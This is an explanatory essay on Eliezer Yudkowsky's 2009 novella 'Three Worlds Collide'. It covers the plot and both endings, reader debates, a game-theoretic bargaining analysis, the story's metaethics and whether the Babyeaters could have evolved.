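# "Three Worlds Collide": Eliezer Yudkowsky's story of three civilizations with incompatible values

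## The story and its two endings

"Three Worlds Collide" is a science-fiction novella that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in eight parts on the blog Overcoming Bias in January and February 2009. A human starship meets two alien species at the same star. One considers eating its own children sacred. The other, which is far stronger than humanity, has abolished its own pain and intends to abolish pain everywhere else. This second species proposes a settlement that would permanently change what humans are. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity accepts the settlement, and in the other, the crew destroys an inhabited solar system to prevent it.

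Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. He was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which called him "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI" (AI that would act in humanity's interest) when it published Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book of his exchanges with the economist Robin Hanson. Both men wrote for Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky (2009) posted the first part of the story on 30 January and another each day, reaching the seventh on 5 February. On the introductory page for *Three Worlds Collide*, he says he wrote it to illustrate points on "naturalistic metaethics and diverse other issues of rational conduct". Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true; a naturalistic version looks for the answer in the natural world.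 He adds that the story proved "widely popular and widely criticized". The novelist Peter Watts, an early admirer, posted *In Praise of Baby-Eating* while the parts were still coming out and urged his readers to catch up "before the genocide starts".

### The setting

The first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, opens in a future where AI and molecular nanotechnology never worked and biotechnology "only sort-of worked". Humanity reached the stars anyway through starlines, wormholes that appear near stars and let ships travel faster than light. More than a billion of them lead away from the Sun, yet every world that humans have explored lies beyond the range of Earth's telescopes, and most colonies are one jump from Earth. The plot depends on two rules: nobody can shut a starline once a ship has opened it, and a starline vanishes if the star at either end is destroyed.

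The science vessel *Impossible Possible World* sets out from the colony system Huygens to investigate a starline that has flared up. At the far end, the crew finds the debris of a nova. A white dwarf had drawn hydrogen from its companion star until the dwarf's surface ignited, and the companion survived. Two alien ships, each from a different species, arrive at the same place. Some readers thought this too neat and suspected that one hidden power had staged both species. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the nova made every starline connected to that star flare at once, which acted as a rendezvous signal. Opening starlines takes a lot of resources, and two civilizations are unlikely to meet directly, but they are more likely to have a neighbouring star in common.

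Lord Akon commands the human ship. He consults his officers, the ship's prediction markets and suggestions that the crew vote up, then decides alone. The Confessor, a hooded officer, guards the crew's sanity. He carries a stunner to use on anyone he judges to have broken down, but his order forbids him to command.

These humans live for centuries, and their values have drifted from ours. In the fourth part, the Confessor, who was born before star travel, tells Akon that his generation nearly attempted a coup when its children legalized rape. Akon finds the old prohibition comically prudish and cannot imagine what harm anyone feared. Yudkowsky added a note supporting present-day law on consent, but the scene makes it hard for readers to see these humans as simply "us".

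### The Babyeaters

The first aliens are crystalline creatures that bounce like pogo sticks and talk in flickers of internal light. Two parents intertwine for days and build their young out of supercooled liquid from their bodies. A parent may produce a hundred children, and the adults eat all but one of them.

The ship's psychologist, newly promoted to Xenopsychologist, works out how this could have evolved. The Babyeaters' ancestors spawned hundreds of young in a season. While they were still about as clever as chimpanzees, they began a kind of farming, tending crystal for food, and kept all the tribe's offspring together in communal pens. There was never enough crystal to feed them all. A parent who put more children into the pen could expect more of its own to survive, so no parent had a reason to hold back. But the tribe raised more healthy young if the adults culled the young in the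 pen and fed the survivors well.

Biologists expect that kind of restraint to collapse among non-relatives, because cheats do best unless the group punishes them. The Babyeaters did punish cheats. They treated a parent who hid a child, or who was lenient with its own during the winnowing, as human tribes treat a traitor. Honour, friendship and loyalty then evolved from the same emotions. Their word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and their symbol for "wrong" is also their symbol for "mercy". When they later had the technology to limit themselves to a single birth, they chose not to, because by then they valued the sacrifice for its own sake.

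Some summaries soften this. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, in its entry for Yudkowsky (2009), *Three Worlds Collide*, describes the aliens as "consuming infants before they reach sentience". In the story, the children are clearly sentient when the adults eat them. Their bodies are tiny but their brains are full-sized, and they talk, run away, and protest as they are swallowed. The narrator remarks that "babies" was a mistranslation and that "preteens" would have been more accurate. In the second part, the ship's Engineer adds that a child's brain is a nugget of hard crystal that resists digestion, so the child probably goes on suffering for about a month. The plot depends on the children being sentient, because the Superhappies later propose eating children before they can think as a remedy.

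In other respects the Babyeaters are admirable. They fought wars of extermination until they discovered the scientific method, and with it the idea that a large group could make a reasonable mistake without deserving death. The users of science then killed everyone who rejected it, and the species has had no war since, though it still executes individual heretics. When they meet the humans, they send their archive and leave their shields down. The machine translation of their greeting includes the line "you have not kicked us therefore you eat babies", because they assume that anyone who behaves decently must share the practice. When they learn that humans do not eat babies, they still do not shoot. They compose a long argument in verse to persuade humanity to start, citing human authorities, including Hitler.

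The human ship could destroy the Babyeaters' ship. The Lord Pilot wants to do so, go home, raise an army and rescue the children. Akon refuses. He sees the encounter as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The Babyeaters have cooperated at great risk. The Confessor won't let the Pilot declare a crusade without saying how it would end, and the crew has no good answer. Extermination and permanent imprisonment would both be monstrous. The Pilot suggests altering the Babyeaters' genes so that they bear one child at a time, but the Xenopsychologist replies that the altered Babyeaters would grow up loathing themselves.

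### The Superhappies

While the crew argues, a third ship arrives, a tentacled blob that absorbs the nova's radiation without shielding. Its occupants have already learned English from material the Babyeaters passed on. Their name for themselves translates as the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People.

Humans store inherited information in DNA and thoughts in the brain. The Superhappies have one system for both, so they exchange thoughts when they have sex, and the crew infers that sex was their first language. Childbirth is their greatest pleasure. They have removed bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict from their lives. They do not assert what they disbelieve, which rules out jokes, modesty and fiction as well as lies. They have also taught themselves not to withhold information. The Lord Pilot later calls them "not very good at deception", but they are not naive about it.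 When Akon hesitates over a question, their spokeswoman tells him she will draw conclusions from his silence.

The Superhappies also feel what others feel. When they understand what happens to the Babyeater children, most of their crew collapses. Command passes to three *kiritsugu*, heirs to a tradition of people who gave up happiness to be better at helping. One of them, the Lady 3rd, makes the case against humanity, which is that humans suffer and the Superhappies share that suffering. Akon objects that humans chose to keep their pain. She answers that human children did not choose it, since a hurt child has no theory about the meaning of pain and only wants it to stop. The human crew had made the same argument about the Babyeater children. A reader commenting on the third part, *Super Happy People*, complained that Akon forgot to mention genetic modification when the Lady 3rd asked what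 options humans had considered for the Babyeaters. The omission is significant because the Superhappies go on to propose modifying everybody.

At the start of the fifth part, *Three Worlds Decide*, the officers estimate how strong the Superhappies are. The delay before each Superhappy reply grew roughly in proportion to the reply's length, and from that ratio the Lord Programmer concludes that they think between 15 and 30 times as fast as humans. He estimates that their technology is two hundred subjective years ahead of humanity's, which puts them about 1,200 subjective years past their scientific revolution. At their speed of thought, that is 40 to 80 calendar years. The Xenopsychologist guesses only about thirty, because individuals who can pass on whole fields of knowledge during sex should progress faster still. Meanwhile, their ship is feeding on the nova dust and growing by 2% an hour,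 fast enough to double in size in 35 hours, after which it can split in two. These are guesses by frightened people after a few hours' observation, but nothing later in the story contradicts them, and the crew concludes that it cannot win a war.

### The offer and the star weapon

Akon asks the Lady 3rd what her people intend. She proposes that all three species change their values to bring them closer together, with humans giving up pain and the Babyeaters eating only children who are not yet conscious. She expects to have to force the Babyeaters but hopes humans will be more reasonable.

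The Lord Pilot says no, and his colleagues tell him that nobody has offered him that option. The Engineer then reports that Babyeater and human physics differ on one constant, by ten orders of magnitude. It measures how strongly the force behind starlines couples to the force that holds atomic nuclei together. According to human textbooks, the coupling is so weak that measuring it took a generator the size of a very small moon. The Engineer has tested the Babyeater figure with the ship's drive and found it correct. Human physicists had falsified their figure because the true value means that any ship with a medium-sized drive can make a star explode. They had made up the giant generator so that nobody would check.

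The Pilot sees at once that if they blow up the surviving star in the nova system, its starlines will disappear and the Superhappies can never reach humanity. Only the crew will die, and the officers are ready to. Akon reminds them that the Superhappies would also lose their route to the Babyeaters, and the children would go on dying indefinitely. He tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept.

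She then asks whether humans are allied with the Babyeaters. Akon blurts out "No", and her ship destroys the Babyeater vessel. She explains that its crew had refused her terms and that its loss will make the coming invasion easier. Transforming the Babyeaters should take several weeks, and humanity's turn will come afterwards. As Akon orders the ship home, the Lord Pilot screams and lunges. The fifth part ends as the Confessor, standing behind "his target", draws his stunner.

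### The readers' challenge

Yudkowsky told his readers that he had written one ending, then noticed another possibility and written that too. In the first ending, the Confessor stuns the Lord Pilot. Yudkowsky withheld the second, which would become the True Ending only if someone suggested it in the comments before he posted the first ending the next day. Otherwise, the first would be the True Ending. Readers would get the same three remaining parts either way. He borrowed the scheme from visual novels, a form of interactive fiction in which one storyline often has both a Normal Ending and a True Ending. "True" here means only that the events happened in the story's world, not that Yudkowsky thought the choice was right. The label depended on whether commenters could come up with the second ending, and they did not vote on which ending was better.

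The fifth part has drawn 141 comments, more than any of the other first seven. Plenty of readers wanted the Confessor to stun Akon, or everyone. Several would have threatened to detonate the star unless the Superhappies left humanity alone. One asked whether people might keep the capacity for pain, switched off until they chose otherwise. Another proposed waiting a week for the Superhappy fleet to pass into Babyeater space and then setting off the bomb. And at least two found the answer Yudkowsky had in mind, which was to go back one jump and destroy Huygens. The ship at the nova can cut different links depending on which star it blows up:

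| Star destroyed | Can the Superhappies reach humanity? | Can they reach the Babyeaters? | Humans killed by the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | None |
| The star in the nova system | No | No | The crew |
| Huygens | No | Yes | The crew and the population of Huygens |

One reader doubted that this was permanent, since there might be undiscovered starlines. Yudkowsky replied, after the seventh part, that another meeting was exceedingly unlikely because the starline network is unrelated to ordinary space.

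### The Normal Ending

In the sixth part, the Confessor stuns the Lord Pilot, Akon's decision stands, and humanity accepts the Superhappies' terms. When LessWrong, which now hosts the story, reran it in 2013, a reader in the thread *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending* found two faults with this ending. The story introduced a weapon that was never used, and the Superhappies gave people no way to decline. The second fault seemed to this reader like a beginner's error for a species devoted to happiness, since having no acceptable choice is what drives people to suicide. Another reader replied that the Superhappies had already proved to be imperfect judges of human psychology.

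The first reader also suspected that Yudkowsky had never given this ending his full attention. Its length fits that suspicion, since LessWrong lists it as a three-minute read and the True Ending as an eight-minute read, followed by an epilogue. But Yudkowsky says he wrote this ending first. The weapon also matters here, because it gives Akon a means of saving humanity as it is. He gives that up for the sake of alien children, whereas without the weapon he would merely be surrendering to a stronger power.

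### The True Ending

In the seventh part, the Confessor stuns Akon. He admits that Akon was sane, but Akon was also honest and would keep his promise, which the Confessor could not allow. The Confessor breaks his vows by giving orders, and the others start calling him Kiritsugu.

The ship returns to Huygens, and the crew warns the system by opening a contract on the prediction markets. They bet nearly everything they own that the starline to Earth will become impassable in three hours and 41 minutes, and that every human left in the system will die within thirty minutes after that. The size of the bet gives every trader in the system a reason to take the warning seriously. Married traders drop their positions and run to get their children to a starport.

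The President of the planet's central clearinghouse calls the ship. She already knew that a single ship could destroy a star, so she guesses what the crew is about to do. She protests that they have not left enough time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children, and that ships from Earth could evacuate everybody in eight hours. She demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the *Impossible* if the crew refuses. Her own Confessor argues that any added chance of the aliens arriving puts the whole species at risk, then stuns her. Readers also questioned the deadline. Yudkowsky answered that a delay of eight *days* would have made the Superhappies' arrival practically certain, which does not really explain why eight hours was too long. The Lady 3rd had estimated that dealing with the Babyeaters would take several weeks, but she had not promised to stay out of Huygens until then.

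The President also asks why such powerful aliens let the ship go. The Pilot says the crew arranged for them to hear a plausible lie. Strictly, nobody lied to them, because Akon meant what he said. The deceit began when the Confessor took away his power to act on it.

The *Impossible* uses its drive to build up a feedback loop inside the star. The drive's force makes nuclear fusion easier, and more fusion generates more of the force. Once the loop sustains itself, nobody can stop it. Ships are still escaping towards Earth when the starline fails, and others that stayed to load one more child are too late. Fifteen billion people die. The crew's report to humanity ends with the Pilot's words, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

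The eighth part covers the nine minutes before the blast reaches the ship. The Kiritsugu confesses that he raped and murdered a girl when he was seventeen, and wonders whether he has now made up for it. The Engineer, who was born on Huygens, says that they have just killed fifteen billion people. When this begins to hurt him, the Lady Sensory suggests that he ask the Kiritsugu to stun him so that he never has to wake. He refuses: "Because if hurting is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right." Someone asks the Kiritsugu whether he can now die without regrets. He laughs, the others laugh with him, and the text breaks off mid-word as he tells them not to be ridiculous.

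## The Superhappies' offer analysed as a bargain

Akon makes his first strategic decision before he knows anything about the aliens. The *Impossible* survives in the nova's debris by absorbing the radiation. The reaction that powers its absorbers could also power a beam that stops the same reaction on another ship, which would then roast at once. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the Lord Pilot therefore wants to switch on a deflector. Akon asks whether the aliens have switched on theirs. They have not, so he tells the Pilot to get the deflector ready but leave it off.

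The Pilot objects that the strangers lose nothing by leaving their shield down, because their reaction is ten times weaker than the human one and the *Impossible* could break any shield they put up. They may also tempt the humans to leave theirs down too. This is a good objection, since a show of goodwill proves little if an enemy could make it without losing anything. Akon replies with a better argument, that the strangers could have fired before the humans noticed them and gave up that advantage in order to talk.

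The Babyeaters send an archive containing petabytes of data. Akon sends less in return, and withholds the engineering behind any technology less than a hundred years old. Neither crew foresees that the exchange will give the humans the star weapon and the Superhappies a head start, since the Superhappies already have the human files when they arrive, while the humans know nothing about the Superhappies.

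Akon's choices rest on a belief that no species could colonize space without understanding the Prisoner's Dilemma. "You assume too much," the Confessor tells him. "They are aliens." Once Akon learns about the star weapon, he can argue more strongly that a species unable to cooperate would have blown up its own stars by now. But that only shows that a species he meets can keep peace among its own members. The Babyeaters' science fiction includes monsters who don't eat their children and have to be exterminated. The Superhappies have no crime or war among themselves, yet they are about to invade two civilizations.

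Yudkowsky had written about this kind of encounter a few months earlier in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, which argues that the usual version of the game, with two arrested criminals, misleads readers because they sympathize with the accomplice. A true dilemma needs a partner whose gains mean nothing to you, so that betrayal seems both right and profitable. Akon faces such a dilemma with the Babyeaters, since betraying them might save their children.

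The Superhappies are a different problem because the humans at first have no way to hurt them. One reader of the fifth part asked why anyone thought "no" was an option, since refusing would get the crew killed without stopping the changes. A commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* pointed out that science fiction had used game theory for first contact since Murray Leinster's *First Contact* (1945). In that story, a human crew and an alien crew are each afraid to go home in case the other follows, and they escape by swapping ships. The swap works because each crew is a danger to the other. Akon has no comparable threat to bargain with until the Engineer reports his discovery.

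### Whether they understood each other

A LessWrong post, *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, objects that no species in the story checks whether it has understood the others. The post borrows the psychologist Steven Pinker's distinction between shared and common knowledge. Two generals have shared knowledge if each has learned the enemy's position. They have common knowledge only if each also knows that the other knows, and so on, and they need it to attack together safely. The humans take "compromise" to mean the forced remodelling of their species, but nobody asks what the word means to beings for whom conversation is sex. The post proposes that, before negotiating, each species restate the other's central position in its own words and have the other side rate the restatement for accuracy. Low ratings would indicate that part of the conflict might be a misunderstanding.

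A commenter replied that this rejects the story's premise, like asking whether the trolley has brakes in the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley to save lives. The commenter added that the translator is practically a superintelligent AI. The Superhappies do improve their "Cultural Translator" from version 2 to version 16 by the time they make their offer. The Lady 3rd also checks whether Akon's nod means assent.

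Still, the post is right on an important point. In *The Super Happy People*, the Lady 3rd admits that her species is "still trying to untangle" how humans can prefer pleasure and yet endorse theories that favour pain. She proposes to remove something from humanity before she understands why people want to keep it. In the Normal Ending, a quarter of the *Impossible*'s crew kill themselves after learning the terms, and the human authorities hide the suicides from the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop them. A round of restatements might have revealed that danger in time, but it probably wouldn't have ended the quarrel. When Akon protests that humans chose their pain, the Lady 3rd understands him well enough, and replies that this "matters less to our values than to yours".

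### The terms

The full offer goes well beyond an end to pain. All three species would end up eating infants.

| Species | What it must accept | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating only children who are not yet conscious; losing bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Two more species that eat their infants |
| Humans | Losing bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; having extra infants and eating most of them just before they become conscious | Superhappies with a sense of humour, who make art that humans enjoy; the gift of "untranslatable 2" |
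| Superhappies | Having and eating extra infants in the same way; learning humour and art; taking pleasure in more complex things | Relief from the other species' pain; sex with humans, using mechanical aids |

The Superhappies could give the unconscious Babyeater children an instinct to run, scream and raise simple objections, so that the winnowing would still look much the same. They would change themselves too, provided that their total pleasure did not fall significantly and their new sense of humour did not involve lying. "Untranslatable 2" is their counterpart to love, and seems to come from sharing thoughts during sex. The Lady 3rd calls it a gift, though it would also give her people the sex with humans that they "greatly desire".

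She presents all this as a starting point for negotiation and says she ought to hear the humans' own proposal first. Akon never makes one. He asks for time to think, confers with his officers, and accepts the opening bid. One reader called the crew "awful at bargaining", which seems fair.

### Paying with one's own values

The Lady 3rd wants to "combine and compromise the utility functions" of the three species until they "mutually satisfice". A utility function ranks outcomes numerically by how much an agent prefers them, and to satisfice is to settle for a good enough outcome. The simplest way to combine several functions is to give each a weight, add them up, and choose the outcome with the highest total. Caspar Oesterheld recommends something similar in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He argues that civilizations too far apart ever to meet can still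 cooperate if they reason alike, and that they gain most when everyone maximizes the same impartially weighted sum. The Superhappies want to change the values themselves, whereas Oesterheld's cooperators keep their own values and act on the sum because they expect to do better by those values.

Another LessWrong post, *Babyeater's dilemma*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the appeal of compromise. Ten civilizations with different values live on ten worlds. Each civilization scores 10 for a world run on its own values, 1 for a world run on another's, and 3 for a world run on a compromise. Each scores 10 + 9 × 1 = 19 if they all follow their own values and 10 × 3 = 30 if they all compromise. But a civilization that follows its own values while the other nine compromise scores 10 + 9 × 3 = 37, so each is still tempted to cheat.

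Commenters doubted that any compromise could be worth 3 to every species, since some pairs of values may have no useful compromise between them. They also questioned the assumption that a civilization cares as much about distant aliens as about its own members. The Superhappies' offer still requires the other species to care about distant aliens to some degree, because the Superhappies are offering in return to become a species that others are glad to have in the universe. That might matter to the Babyeaters, who wrote a long hymn urging strangers to eat their own children. It may matter less to the humans, whose officers show no sign of having minded that the Superhappies didn't tell jokes.

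In an ordinary trade, a farmer who swaps wheat for cloth still wants the same things afterwards, so he can judge whether the swap was worth it. But people who accept the Superhappies' terms will judge the deal by the values it gave them. In the Normal Ending, Akon expects that the survivors, once changed, will regret not eating the bodies of dead infants. Their later contentment would be little evidence of whether the deal was good for the people who agreed to it.

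### Whether the offer was fair

Akon believes that the Superhappies would have proposed the same settlement from a position of weakness. He points out that the humans never considered compensating the Babyeaters. The Normal Ending partly supports him, because the Superhappies start keeping their side of the bargain early. When their fleet reaches Earth, the grotesque tentacled ships have become iridescent crystal, which both humans and Babyeaters would find beautiful.

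Several readers thought the Babyeaters' refusal showed otherwise. If one side writes the terms, likes them and attacks whoever turns them down, its approval proves nothing. One commenter suggested that the Superhappies should at least have offered more until they found a deal the Babyeaters would accept, even if it was more than the Superhappies were willing to give. That would have given the two sides limits to negotiate between. Another commenter reversed the roles and asked what readers would think if powerful Babyeaters made a one-sided offer to a primitive Superhappy ship and destroyed it when the crew refused.

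Humans never asked for the compensation the Superhappies offered. The Lady 3rd calls humans "symmetrists" when Akon explains that he spared the Babyeater ship because its crew had spared his. A commenter on *The Super Happy People* thought she had misread him, since he was reasoning about the Prisoner's Dilemma and did not believe in general that both sides must change alike. Another reader concluded that humans could have told the Superhappies to stay as they were and asked for smaller changes to humanity in return.

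A reader asked what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting species that all pulled their values in the same direction. The answer depends on how much weight each newcomer gets. Suppose the three species merge with equal weight, and the union then meets ten more species in turn. If the union splits the difference evenly with each newcomer, the human share of its values falls from a third to about 1 in 3,000. If every original species keeps an equal share, the human share falls only to 1 in 13. The Lady 3rd doesn't mention a rule for this, and Akon doesn't ask about it.

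### A worked example

The human position looks very different once the crew has the star weapon. A few invented numbers, which leave out the Babyeaters, help to show why. In the milder deal, humans might give up pain in childhood but let adults switch it back on, and nobody would have to eat infants. In the still milder deal, they might promise only to treat children's pain better.

| Outcome | Value to humans | Value to Superhappies |
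|---|---|---|
| The Superhappies change humanity by force | 1 | 9 |
| Humanity accepts the offer | 4 | 8 |
| The two sides agree on a milder deal | 8 | 5 |
| The two sides agree on a still milder deal | 9 | 2 |
| The crew destroys Huygens | 7 | 0 |

Which deal is reasonable depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash required that a solution leave no mutual gain unused, treat identically placed parties alike, not depend on the units in which each side measures its utility, and stay the same if an option that nobody chose disappears. Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. It selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, where each side's gain is its payoff under the deal minus its disagreement payoff.

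If the alternative to a deal is force, the disagreement point is (1, 9), with the human payoff first. No deal in the table gives the Superhappies more than 9. Their offer of (4, 8) gives them one point less than force would and gives humans three more. They don't need to make this concession, and their generosity impresses Akon.

If the alternative is the destruction of Huygens, the disagreement point is (7, 0). Humans should now refuse the offer, because 4 is less than 7. Both sides would prefer the milder deal, (8, 5), to the True Ending, since humans gain 1 and the Superhappies gain 5, for a product of 5. The still milder deal, (9, 2), gives each side a gain of 2, for a product of 4, so Nash's rule selects (8, 5). Nash also let the parties draw lots between deals. A one-in-three chance of (9, 2), with (8, 5) otherwise, raises the product to about 5.3.

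The choice between the two milder deals is close. If humans valued the True Ending at 7.5, the product would be 2.5 for (8, 5) and 3 for (9, 2), so the rule would favour (9, 2), because a side that minds the catastrophe less can demand more. If the deaths at Huygens brought the human figure down to 3, the original offer would be better than no deal, but its product would be only 8, compared with 25 for (8, 5).

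### Why nobody makes the better deal

The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to reach one. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, especially when striking first brings an advantage or one side is growing stronger. The humans and the Superhappies face all of these problems.

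The Superhappies presumably know that a ship can destroy a star, since the Babyeaters don't treat this as a secret, but they may not know that the humans have found out. The crew would have to tell them in order to bargain with the weapon, and the Superhappy ship, if still nearby, could fire first. The Engineer doesn't want to use the modified drive until the Superhappies have gone, in case they notice. The Babyeater crew's fate suggests that he is right to worry, because the Superhappies destroyed the one ship that could have carried a warning home. One reader wondered how the Superhappies could hope to conquer a species that knew how to cut its own starlines, and part of the answer is that they were counting on surprise.

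The crew could have returned to Huygens and made the threat from there, but they might have had little time. In the Normal Ending, a Superhappy embassy arrives close behind the *Impossible* and releases a swarm of small ships to observe the human starline network. Once one of those ships got past Huygens, destroying the star would no longer keep humanity hidden. This is a better argument for the Confessor's short deadline than the one Yudkowsky gave readers.

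The Superhappies would also have to believe the threat, and the reaction of the President at Huygens shows how hard it would be for humans to carry out. Some readers wanted to take the decision away from humans. One suggested installing tamper-resistant self-destruct devices at the nova and the colony one jump back, and another proposed rigging inhabited star systems to explode automatically if a Superhappy ship appeared. Both plans need time and assume that a far more advanced species couldn't disarm the devices.

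Even if the parties agreed to a deal, it might not last. The Superhappies don't lie, and the Lady 3rd defends the attack on the Babyeater ship by saying her ship had "promised them nothing", which suggests that a promise would have mattered. But a sincere promise is less reassuring from a species that edits its own values and grows stronger every day. The humans are even less reliable, because Akon can't speak for all humankind. He warns the Lady 3rd of this, and in the True Ending the Confessor soon proves him right.

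### Betrayal or the best reply

Readers disagreed about whether the Confessor's trick was a betrayal. An early commenter who wanted to blow up a star called it defecting against a partner who had already chosen to cooperate. Akon would have agreed, since he thinks the Superhappies have cooperated "as fairly as they could". Others said the Superhappies had defected first by attacking a crew that had threatened nobody. One concluded that humans should cooperate with the weaker aliens and defect against the stronger ones.

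Another reader argued that the labels were misleading, because cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma stands for whatever choice is best once you consider how your way of deciding affects the other player. In the story, this reader said, the closest equivalent was to let Akon mislead the Superhappies in good faith and then destroy Huygens. The same reader thought that more rational parties could have done better. The humans would have revealed the weapon and used it to negotiate terms that both sides preferred to the True Ending, and the Superhappies would have had a rule against destroying a ship that made such a threat. This is the (8, 5) deal. The Superhappies end up with 0 instead because they fire on those who refuse them, so nobody dares to tell them the truth.

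The case for keeping one's word depends on what happens in encounters with other species. A commenter on *The Super Happy People* opposed war on the Babyeaters because the next species might be stronger than humanity, and asked how we would want it to treat us. That is a good reason for the strong to show restraint towards the weak, but it is less clear that it obliges the weak to be honest with a conqueror.

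One reader suspected that deception couldn't work. The Lady 3rd says that her talks with the Babyeaters failed "as predicted", and she treats Akon's decision as strong evidence of what other human leaders would decide. If she can predict people that well, the crew faces something like Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor has already set the rewards according to what it expects you to choose. She should then have foreseen the Confessor's move and kept the ship from leaving, but in the True Ending she lets it go. She had asked the Confessor earlier whether he was the real decision-maker on board, and he had said no, which was true at the time.

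## What the story claims about values, and how readers replied

When the crew first learns what the aliens do to their children, the Lady Sensory asks whether humans could convince them that this is wrong. "I don't believe that's how it works," the Confessor replies. The Xenopsychologist thinks that success would be a disaster, because the Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and would exterminate themselves if they came to see the winnowing as humans do.

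The Babyeaters already know that their children are conscious, suffer and beg to live, so the humans can't persuade them by supplying a missing fact. Peter Watts enjoyed this predicament in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, where he called the aliens' civilization "undeniably moral" and remarked that the crew has a surprisingly hard time explaining why eating babies is wrong.

### Two meanings of "should"

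Yudkowsky set out his own explanation in a series of blog posts in 2008 and restated part of it after the story ended. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, he imagines humans who feel no hurt when they see others hurting. They would decide what to do by asking a different question, "What should* we do?", and might conclude that keeping slaves was all right*. The asterisk marks a change of meaning, so slavery could be all right* and still be wrong.

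When humans call something right, they refer to what their own moral reasoning tracks, such as children's lives, happiness and freedom. The Babyeaters use their word for something else. A Babyeater could agree that eating children is wrong in the human sense and keep doing it, because it isn't trying to do what humans mean by right. One of the 2008 posts makes a similar point with imaginary creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct sizes, which turn out to be prime numbers. They would be mistaken to call a heap of 91 correct, because 91 is 7 × 13, but caring about heaps is not itself a mistake.

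A reader of *The Baby-Eating Aliens* thought the Babyeaters were not very alien, since their main value seemed to be sacrifice for the group. Another replied that this confused the origin of the value with its content. Winnowing once helped the tribe, but the Babyeaters now hold it as a terminal value, something they want for its own sake. Human parental love is similar. Evolution favoured it because children carry their parents' genes, but parents who learn this don't love their children any less.

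The theory resembles relativism, the view that "right" means whatever the speaker's own group approves of, but it differs on what happens when the group's values change. If humans came to approve of eating children, a relativist would have to say that it had become right for them. On Yudkowsky's view it would still be wrong, and humans would merely have stopped caring that it was wrong. By the same reasoning, the Superhappies' settlement would not become right just because the altered humans approved of it.

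Two readers argued about this under the seventh part. Simon said that he bought ice cream instead of saving starving children, and took this as evidence of what humans value. He thought that if Yudkowsky derived morality from human values, such evidence could undermine it. Nick Tarleton called that a common mistake and referred him to an earlier post. Simon took the post to mean that eating babies would be wrong even if the Babyeaters had changed humans to like it, but he answered that humans pursue what is right only because of the values they happen to have. Yudkowsky can accept this, because his theory is about what the word "right" refers to and allows that people care about what is right because of their values.

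Another complaint is that Yudkowsky privileges human values. One commenter on Watts's post argued that nobody could call the Babyeaters "simply wrong" without making human standards the norm for everyone, and added that groups with this attitude have a bad record. Yudkowsky does use a human standard, but that standard need not refer to humans. Slavery, for example, is wrong because of what it does to slaves, and people come to see that through sympathy. The theory also doesn't require humans to impose their standard on others, so Akon can find the winnowing monstrous and still decide against a war.

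D. B. Ellis, whom that commenter was answering, preferred ideal observer theory, which holds that an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. On this theory, the Babyeaters really are mistaken. Ellis thought evolution had left them unable to judge their own practice impartially, and suggested that the Superhappies make them feel what a dying child feels. But the adults already love their children and take pride in overcoming that love, so feeling the pain more vividly might only make the sacrifice seem nobler. Ellis admitted that the experience might not be enough. Ellis also pointed out that "Babyeater morality" is the morality of the one in a hundred who survive, which is a good reason not to treat the species as if it had a single opinion.

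Yudkowsky's account of morality gives a Babyeater no reason to stop eating children, so it will disappoint anyone who expects morality to give every rational being a reason to act, as Kant did.

### Could the Babyeaters have evolved?

Watts, who trained as a marine biologist, thought the aliens were "radically cool" as biology. But Carl Shulman, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked why families wouldn't keep their young in separate pens and feed them from their own share of the food. Babyeater parents can evidently recognize their own children, because some of them cheat by hiding theirs. Many animals feed only their own young, and Shulman thought selective feeding would evolve far more easily than the elaborate social instincts needed for an even-handed cull.

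A communal pen also favors parents who have more young and leave the farming to others, since all the young share the food. Shulman imagined a tribe whose members spend 90% of their effort on reproduction and 10% on food, so they produce 5,000 young but can feed only 30. A gene that made its carriers punish members who farmed too little would help more children survive and help the tribe win its wars, so it would spread.

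By his figures, if births and food each rise in proportion to the effort spent on them, the tribe would do best by spending about 5% of its effort on reproduction. It would then have roughly 285 young and enough food for all of them, so nearly ten times as many children would survive and none would have to be eaten.

Yudkowsky replied that Babyeater infants use few resources, and that the adults cull them just before they start to grow fast and eat a lot. A tribe that had fewer infants would therefore save little, and it might lose the benefit of weeding out the weak. He also argued that because Babyeaters punish anyone who fails to punish a cheat, the whole tribe would oppose a mutant that favoured its own young. Their early wars also wiped out the losers completely, which made selection between tribes unusually strong. In human wars the victors might kill only the men, but Babyeaters don't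 have two sexes.

Shulman replied that one or two determined punishers could use threats to impose a farming norm on everyone else. The custom of eating babies must have spread from a few individuals in much the same way.

Yudkowsky had already conceded that he needed baby-eating aliens, so he "wrote the bottom line first" and then added the explanation. He would have thought it cheating to describe something that evolution could not produce, and he cited a laboratory experiment in which selection between groups of insects had led to cannibalism. A later writer who looked up the paper did not find that result in it. Shulman withdrew the claim that no baby-eating at all would persist. His verdict on the species was "no contradiction, but there is a probabilistic surprise".

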